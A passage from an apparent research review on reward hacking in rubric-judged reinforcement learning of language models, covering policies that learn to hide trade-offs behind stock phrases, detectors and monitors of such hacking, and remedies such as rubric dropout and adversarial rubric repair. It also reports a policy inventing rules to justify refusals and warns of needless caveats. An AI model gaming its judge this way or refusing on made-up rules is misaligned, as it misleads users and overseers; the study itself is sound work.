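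Developers should report these results for each pair of principles. Lee and colleagues found that the answers that took one side split almost evenly overall, 52 to 48 percent, between the roles listed first and second. But in the buyer and seller pair, 48 percent of all answers favoured the buyer and only 14 percent the seller. They wrote half of the questions for each pair to favour one role and half to favour the other, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

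A policy can fail in the opposite direction by reporting conflicts that don't exist. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests for this by giving models instructions without conflicts and counting how often they wrongly detect one and ask an unnecessary question. It also gives them instructions with conflicting constraints and records whether they ask the user to clarify, or point out the conflict and resolve it themselves.

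Evaluators can also ask the policy at each checkpoint to list what each option would sacrifice. If its lists stay good while its ordinary answers mention fewer sacrifices, training has changed what the policy tells users but not what it can identify. Zhu and Lazar found the widest gap between lists and ordinary analyses in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, at 81 to 86 percent for lists and 54 to 58 percent for analyses.

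*MoReBench* is an obvious choice of test because its roughly 23,000 criteria are used to score the reasoning, not the verdict. Developers should separately score the 24 percent of criteria about bringing considerations together, because a decline there could easily be hidden in the overall score. If a policy's success on those criteria fell from 45 to 20 percent and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by only about 6 points, assuming equal weights. If the policy also listed considerations more completely, its gains on other criteria could offset even that drop.

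### Two judges, one starting point

Measurements at successive checkpoints can show that a policy is stating trade-offs less often, but the judge may not be the cause. To find out, researchers would train two policies from the same starting point with the same questions and settings, one on the original judge and the other on a repaired judge that differs only in how it scores stated trade-offs.

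Mahmoud and colleagues did something similar when they changed the judge and kept every training setting fixed. But their two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, differ in many ways, so their results can't show which difference mattered. The repaired judge should be the original model with as small a change as possible, much as Yue and Vance edited only a dozen verdicts. The matched-answer test can confirm that the repair changed $D_{\text{conflict}}$ but not $D_{\text{plain}}$.

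Suppose that the policy states the cost in 40 percent of its answers to conflict questions before training. After training, the rate is 15 percent under the original judge and 38 percent under the repaired one. The effect of the judge is

$$(40-15)-(40-38)=23 \text{ percentage points}$$

So the original judge accounts for 23 of the 25 points lost under it. The other two were lost under both judges, perhaps because training favoured shorter answers.

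This is the effect of replacing one judge with the other, and it doesn't show what was wrong with the original. The original judge may have penalised the admission that the father loses his independence, or it may have ignored the admission and rewarded the phrase "honours his autonomy". To distinguish these, researchers could train a third policy and delete any stated drawback from its answers before the original judge scores them, so that the judge could neither reward nor penalise the admission. If stated drawbacks still fell to about 15 percent, a penalty for admitting them couldn't be the main cause, and the reward for the phrase would become the most likely explanation.

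The reliability of the 23-point figure depends on the number of questions and training runs. With 400 conflict questions and one answer to each, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 29 points. This interval only accounts for chance in the sampled questions and answers. Two runs with the same judge can also end differently because the random seed affects things like the order of the training questions and which answers the policy tries.

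Suppose the researchers trained three policies on each judge, and the final rates were 9, 15 and 21 percent under the original judge and 33, 38 and 43 percent under the repaired one. The averages are still 15 and 38, but an interval for the difference, based on the variation between runs, is about 10 to 36 points. Asking more questions would do little to narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three runs per judge.

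Each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took about a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, so six similar runs would take nine days on the same machines, which a company that trains models this way could afford. Researchers would also need more questions to detect a smaller effect. To detect a difference between 38 and 33 percent four times out of five, they would need about 1,400 conflict questions for each policy, even if every run with the same judge gave identical results.

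The people who count the downsides mentioned in each answer shouldn't know which policy produced it. They should also look at several checkpoints, because repairing the judge might only delay the decline in that count.

### What general detectors would miss

A developer can't run an experiment like this for every possible fault, so researchers have looked for general signs that training has gone wrong. The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, measures how closely a policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write with the rubric in front of it. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy makes those answers with and without the rubric:

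$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $o_{i,j}$ is one of those answers. $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the answer's average log-probability per token with the rubric in the prompt, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity without it. On average, $\Delta$ can't be above zero. For example, if $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.9 and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is −1.3, $\Delta$ is −0.4. If training then raises $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ to −1.0, $\Delta$ rises to −0.1, which means the policy now writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

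In the four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of frontier models. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas GPT-4o-mini's reward did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked two ways the measure could mislead. Longer answers didn't explain the results, because answers grew most in the runs where $\Delta$ stalled. The rubric-guided answers didn't get worse during training either. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 from the panel, higher than the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini ever scored without the rubric.

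However, $\Delta$ can reveal hidden trade-offs only as well as the rubric covers them. If no criterion covers the downside, answers written with the rubric in view may omit it too, and $\Delta$ can keep rising while the policy stops mentioning what the father loses. In the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B, $\Delta$ rose until the end of training even though the panel, judging without a rubric, usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

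Adding a criterion about the trade-off might not be enough, because the policy itself has to interpret the criterion. A policy that treats "honours his autonomy" as an adequate statement of the trade-off would write the phrase with or without the rubric. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single sentence. Suppose a 25-token admission in a 500-token answer becomes much less likely, with its log-probability falling by an average of 2 per token. That lowers $\Delta$ by 0.1 on that question. If 5 percent of questions involve a conflict, the overall figure falls by only 0.005.

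Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the part of the score that comes from a planted cue. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, and measures how common that pattern is at different steps to narrow down when it took hold. They tested the agent on the six runs in which their policies had learned to exploit a cue.

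The table compares its estimates of when the hacking started with those of other detectors. The general coding agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without the specialised search procedure. The fixed monitor used Qwen3.5-plus to read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total error over the runs detected (steps) | Runs missed | Approximate cost per run |
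|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Coding agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Coding agent, using Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 3 | $0.003 |

The specialised agent came within 16 steps of the true start in five runs. Its largest error, 82 steps, was in the run with the format cue, which spread so gradually that the true start is debatable. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs, with or without access to the scores. Wang and colleagues explain that a single answer can look perfectly good, so the habit is visible only when one compares answers from different stages of training. A developer who checks a few of the latest answers for hidden trade-offs would have the same difficulty.

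These errors measure only the agent's timing, and it sometimes gave the wrong reason. In the run where the planted cue was a warm closing, it was only seven steps off but named padding with commentary as the cause. A version of the agent running on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B named longer answers. A developer who trusted either explanation might shorten the answers and leave the cue in place. Because a policy had learned to exploit a cue in every run tested, the results also don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

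Wang and colleagues caution that their examples mostly involve words and structures that leave visible traces, and that detecting subtler hacks may require closer comparison of meaning or human review. The agent might well detect "honours his autonomy" spreading through the daughter's answers and others like them. It would have more trouble detecting that sentences about what someone stands to lose had become rarer, because each is worded differently and they appear only where principles conflict.

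## What can be changed in the judge or the reward, and what might policies exploit next?

Developers have tried capping the judge's confidence, adding judges with opposed outlooks, and having the judge reason before it scores, with mixed results. Newer proposals change the rubric or how its points become a reward. Most target padding and empty claims of quality, so it isn't obvious whether they would also help with hidden trade-offs.

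### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training rewards the same phrase at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria before computing rewards. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and makes a new random selection at the next step.

Researchers tested dropout by training Qwen3 policies with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policies on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's scores rose, peaked and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Dropout usually made the fall smaller. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the largest gains in Claude's scores were 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult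 part of HealthBench, and 7.0 points on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

The 3-point gain is uncertain because the 4-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 23.2 to 26.2 in one dropout run, but a second dropout run with the same settings averaged 23.1. The 7-point gain, from 50.4 to 57.4, comes from a single run with dropout and a single run without it. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest policy's best checkpoint scored about the same with dropout (31.5) as without it (31.2). A developer who can score each checkpoint with a stronger judge could therefore get much of the benefit on that benchmark by stopping training in time.

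Dropout can't create a reward for something the rubric never mentions. Let $u_i$ be the weighted points of answer $i$ minus the average of its group, and let $\tilde u_i$ be the same quantity after each criterion has dropped out with probability $f$. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i$$

On average, dropping half the criteria therefore halves every lead without changing which response is ahead. But the formula describes scores before GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which also changes with each draw of criteria, so the result may not hold exactly after that step.

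On the first invented rubric for the daughter's question, which had four criteria, answer B scored ten and answer A seven, because A lost three points for autonomy. Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it can drop only one of these four at a time. If it drops autonomy, which would happen on a quarter of the steps, A and B tie. If it drops anything else, B still leads. A never leads, because none of the criteria rewards what it does better.

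If the rubric contains a criterion for stating what the father loses, dropout removes it as often as any other. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria as a possible extension but didn't test it.

Dropout might still help indirectly, by slowing the drift towards templates that leave less room for substance. Some ResearchQA criteria concern limitations, the closest thing in this study to a stated downside. At step 600, the 8-billion-parameter policy met 52.4 percent of these criteria without dropout and 64.8 percent when about half the criteria were dropped. The 4-billion-parameter policy did not improve, meeting 51.0 percent without dropout and 50.5 percent with it.

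A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. Suppose a rubric lists the father's autonomy, dignity and independence separately, and one phrase satisfies all three. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear together one time in eight, whereas block dropout removes them together half the time. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, although ordinary dropout had scored higher in an earlier pair of runs in one of those settings. With block dropout, B's phrase still earns reward whenever the three criteria are kept.

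### Repairing the rubric before training

The missing criterion has to come from somewhere, and one source is an attack on the rubric. Qin and colleagues used attacks to measure how weak generated rubrics are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use them to make repairs. Applied to the daughter's question, their method, RubricArmor, would run like this:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question alone.
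2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the user. It also describes the failure. It might submit answer B and point out that the plan overrides the wishes it claims to honour.
3. A verifier grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
4. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the failure is real and does substantial harm.
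5. A repair agent rewrites the rubric, perhaps adding "says that taking the keys goes against the father's wishes". The verifier must now fail the answer on at least one criterion, and a review agent must approve the change.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted repair.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Accuracy at picking the better answer was 70.1 percent with rubrics written straight from the question, 74.0 percent with the best competing method and 77.1 percent with repaired rubrics. The repairs mostly rewrote criteria rather than adding new ones, and on one group of tests the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a concrete bad answer.

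Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. Policies trained on repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 benchmark results, including every one that corrected for length or style. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right. All these benchmarks were judged by GPT-4.1, one of the models that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled with invented rules.

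Whether the loop catches hidden trade-offs depends on the fourth step. The daughter asked how to stop her father driving, and answer B tells her. Under their instructions, the quality judge can't impose requirements that the task doesn't support, and the attacker can't count a missing optional detail as a substantial failure. These rules are sensible, because without them the loop would fill rubrics with unnecessary requirements. But a judge that doesn't recognize why the father's loss matters to the daughter will treat mentioning it as optional, and the rubric won't change.

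The attacker, the quality judge and both repair agents were also the same model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in the main experiments. If that model overlooks a conflict in one role, it will probably overlook it in all of them. A developer could avoid this by giving the quality judge a human-written list of what an honest answer must concede, like the certificates that Qin and colleagues used. The repair loop could then turn those concessions into criteria for a judge that is cheap to run. People would still have to write lists for enough questions, and RubricArmor doesn't make that easier.

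### A separate score for each principle

Another approach scores the principles separately before combining them. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on one principle at a time, such as factuality, empathy or toxicity, and trained a preference model for each of a dozen principles. When principles conflict, the conflict is visible in the separate scores, for example when an answer scores high on safety and low on autonomy.

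Reinforcement learning needs a single number, however, so the scores have to be combined. Williams tried seven ways to do this, and the table applies four of them to invented scores for the daughter's question. A gets 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for autonomy. B gets 0.9 for both, because the autonomy model scores B's phrase as if it were true.

| How the scores combine | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
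| Average | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Average minus the variance | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The last three methods make the problem worse here because they favour answers that score reasonably well on everything. When principles genuinely conflict, an honest answer gets one low score, so penalising low scores increases the reward for hiding the conflict. For example, taking the lowest score doubles B's lead.

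If the phrase doesn't raise the autonomy model's score, both answers score 0.9 and 0.3 on the two principles, and every method gives a tie. Another principle, such as candour, is needed to break it. If A scores 0.9 on candour and B scores 0.4, their averages become 0.70 and 0.53, so A wins clearly. But if the reward is the lowest score, both answers still get 0.3, and the difference in candour has no effect.

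Williams found no difference between the methods distinguishable from noise, though all of them beat a single preference model. That advantage shrank as the policies grew. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, a tiny model even by 2024 standards, and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the better answer overall, which could easily miss whether answers make any concessions.

When Williams fitted weights for the separate scores to human preferences, only the sycophancy model got a negative weight, which suggests that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A single score would have hidden this tendency. A developer can correct such a weight by hand without collecting new feedback, and could raise the weight on candour the same way.

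Williams also describes distributional preference learning, a 2024 method by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that predicts a range of possible scores for an answer instead of one. The method detected the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in a mixed dataset, although nobody had labelled it. In the earlier case where ten principles favoured one answer and six the other, such a model could predict a wide range of scores where an ordinary preference model shows only a mild preference. A developer who trains on the middle of the range discards that information.

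GDPO, a 2026 method that Yang, Guo and colleagues mention, normalises each component of the reward separately within a group of answers. This could stop scores that vary more from hiding a weak signal about candour, but it would amplify noise in the candour score just as easily.

Separate scores may be more useful for detecting conflicts between principles. When the safety and autonomy models rank two answers to a prompt in opposite orders, the developer can apply a stricter check, only to such prompts, for whether an answer says what its recommendation sacrifices. Comparing A with B wouldn't reveal the conflict, because they recommend the same thing. Comparing a broader sample of answers to the same question should reveal it, as long as some recommend taking the keys and others don't.

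### A new principle for each exploit

Developers can also wait to see what the policy exploits and then forbid it. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model that reads a list of principles along with each answer, so developers can change what it rewards by rewriting the list instead of retraining the model. In early experiments, the policy learned to give general advice instead of concrete solutions, to praise itself, and to add unrequested lessons, such as further worked examples after a maths solution. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and called the result "markedly effective", though they give no figure for it in their account of the method.

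He and colleagues' criterion against self-praise follows the same idea, and so does the suggested rule against claiming to respect a wish that the plan overrides. But someone has to notice a habit before they can write a rule against it, and a missing sentence about the father's loss is much harder to notice than self-praise.

*SALMON*'s method of training its reward model is also poorly suited to conflicts between principles. Each training example includes several randomly chosen principles, and the label follows the one with the largest score difference between the two answers. If one answer scores 2.0 higher on safety and the other scores 1.9 higher on autonomy, the label favours the safer answer and doesn't record the conflict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that balancing conflicting principles can give unexpected results.

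Later systems detect problems automatically. OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method, compares the current policy's answers with those of a control policy at every step and adds criteria based on the differences. This should work especially well for omissions. If the starting policy mentioned the father's independence and the current one doesn't, the judge can find the missing sentence by comparing their answers. The comparison wouldn't help if both policies left out his loss of independence.

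It is less clear how well such additions work against reward hacking. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose between each trained policy's answers and the untrained model's. The policy trained on the ordinary rubric won 3.1 percent of the time. OnlineRubrics raised the win rate to 10.6 percent, while two general criteria requiring everything in an answer to be necessary and correct raised it only to 4.3 percent.

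They also gave more weight to criteria that forbid something, and the resulting policy won 8.5 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues had suspected that these rubrics contained too few such criteria, and this result is some evidence that giving the existing ones more weight isn't enough. Adding the line "be candid about trade-offs" may help just as little.

### Rewarding the admission

A more direct remedy is to reward answers for stating the downside of their advice. In the earlier calculation, a three-point criterion for this cut B's share of the answers to about 3 percent, provided that the judge applied it correctly. The obvious next exploit is answer C, which uses a stock sentence about a difficult balance. If the judge accepts that sentence as a stated downside, C gets every point that A gets without making the plain admission that some judges may penalise. C's opening also fits almost any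 family dilemma, so a policy could learn to write it everywhere, and a developer who counts mentions of conflict would see an apparent improvement.

Some developers already write rules against rewarding answers for surface features. *MetaRubric* (2026) tells its grader to require substance instead of tone, headings or an overlapping topic, and tells a separate reference panel not to reward generic reassurance. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has rules for writing criteria that say to test whether an answer raises trade-offs and deals with them, and to test action instead of acknowledgment, for example whether the answer proposes a way to reduce a risk rather than whether it predicts the risk. These design rules don't show how a policy trained on the resulting criteria would behave.

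The table applies this thinking to the daughter's question. The last column gives invented wording that a policy might try next.

| Criterion | Does C meet it? | What might pass next |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that safety and autonomy conflict | Yes | C already passes |
| Says which one gives way | No | "Safety has to come first" |
| Names something the father would lose | No | "He may have to get used to the bus timetable" |
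| Proposes a way to reduce the loss | No | "Look into other transport options" |
| Says what would change the advice | No | "If circumstances change, think again" |

Each criterion is harder to fake than a mere mention, but a lenient judge could still accept a stock phrase for any of them. It helps to require several at once and link them. For example, the judge could require the answer to name the loss and then offer something that reduces that particular loss. If the father mainly drives to see friends, a lift on Thursdays does this, but a list of bus routes may not.

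*Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, has a pruning step that looks for criteria a weak, evasive answer could pass. It would correctly flag the first row. But it also flags criteria that reward hedging over a usable answer, and criteria that forbid something, because an answer that says nothing passes those. The rule against claiming to respect an overridden wish is a prohibition, so this step might delete the only criterion aimed directly at B. Careless pruning could also treat a statement of what an answer gives up as a hedge. Developers who use such a tool should check what it removes.

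### Tying the admission to the advice

Changing the situation gives a stronger test. A developer could train as well as evaluate the policy on reversed-stakes pairs, such as the daughter's question and the version in which her father has just passed a driving assessment. The policy would earn the reward only if its recommendation changed appropriately between the two.

This alone doesn't catch C, because the policy could change its recommendation correctly and still open both answers with the same sentence about a difficult balance.

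To test the sentence, the developer can hide the recommendation, give a separate model only what the answer says about the conflict, and have it predict which of the two situations the answer was about. C's opening fits both, so the prediction should be right about half the time. A's explanation, that the danger to the father and to others justifies overriding his wishes, should be enough to identify the situation. Pres and colleagues used a similar idea to check whether a model's stated rules were specific enough to write test cases from.

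A policy could beat this test too by writing "the near misses settle it", which reveals the situation without conceding any loss. The reward should therefore require the passage both to identify the situation and to name a loss from a list written by people, which wouldn't include the bus timetable.

The pairs also need some variety, or the policy will learn to change its advice whenever the words "driving assessment" appear. Some pairs should differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the car, and the advice should stay the same. Using pairs roughly doubles the number of answers the policy has to write for these questions, which is one reason to reserve them for prompts with a known conflict.

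### Caveats that nobody needs

Rewarding admissions creates the opposite danger, that the policy starts adding caveats to answers that have no drawbacks worth mentioning. Even a fairly accurate detector of conflicts could cause this. Suppose 5 percent of prompts contain a conflict that the user needs to hear about, and the detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. The policy could then earn a bonus for a caveat on 14.5 percent of prompts, and on about two-thirds of those the caveat would be useless.

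Ryu and colleagues offer a way to make useless sentences costly. They split an answer into sentences and have a judge match each one to the rubric's criteria. A criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share, so repetition earns less and less. *Precision* is the share of sentences that earn enough credit and are factually correct. *Recall* is the usual weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The reward combines them:

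$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On the medical questions, this cut the average answer from 9,195 to 3,533 characters. The trained policy beat the untrained model 68.0 percent of the time instead of 3.1 percent, but recall fell from 35.7 to 32.5 percent.

The same formula can lower the reward for candour if the rubric has no criterion for it. Suppose A has ten sentences, meets every criterion, and earns credit for every sentence except the one about what the father loses. Its precision is 0.9 and its reward is 0.95. B leaves that sentence out and gets 1.00. The grader might prevent this by matching A's sentence to the autonomy criterion, but nothing guarantees that it will.

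If the rubric has thirteen points and three of them are for the stated cost, the order reverses. A now gets 1.00. B earns the other ten points with no wasted sentences and gets 0.87. C earns the same ten points but wastes one sentence in ten on its stock opening, so it gets 0.83. A precision term and a criterion for the stated cost therefore work well together, at least in theory, but the precision term alone could make the problem worse.

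The judge still has to decide which sentences are necessary, and that is difficult. Ryu and colleagues compared the judge they chose for training with the majority view of three frontier models. The correlation was 0.853 for which answer was better overall, but only 0.534 for whether a sentence was necessary. Deriving necessity from the rubric worked better than asking the judge directly, so the result again depends on what the rubric contains.

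A reward for stating what someone would lose could also encourage the policy to invent losses, much as the Llama policy trained by Liu and colleagues invented rules to justify refusing. An answer might warn that the father will lose his job, though he retired years ago. Checking each stated loss against the daughter's message would catch that. A policy that switches to advice involving no loss would be harder to catch. It could suggest a gentle conversation about driving, which takes nothing from the father and gives the answer no loss to state, but leaves him driving.
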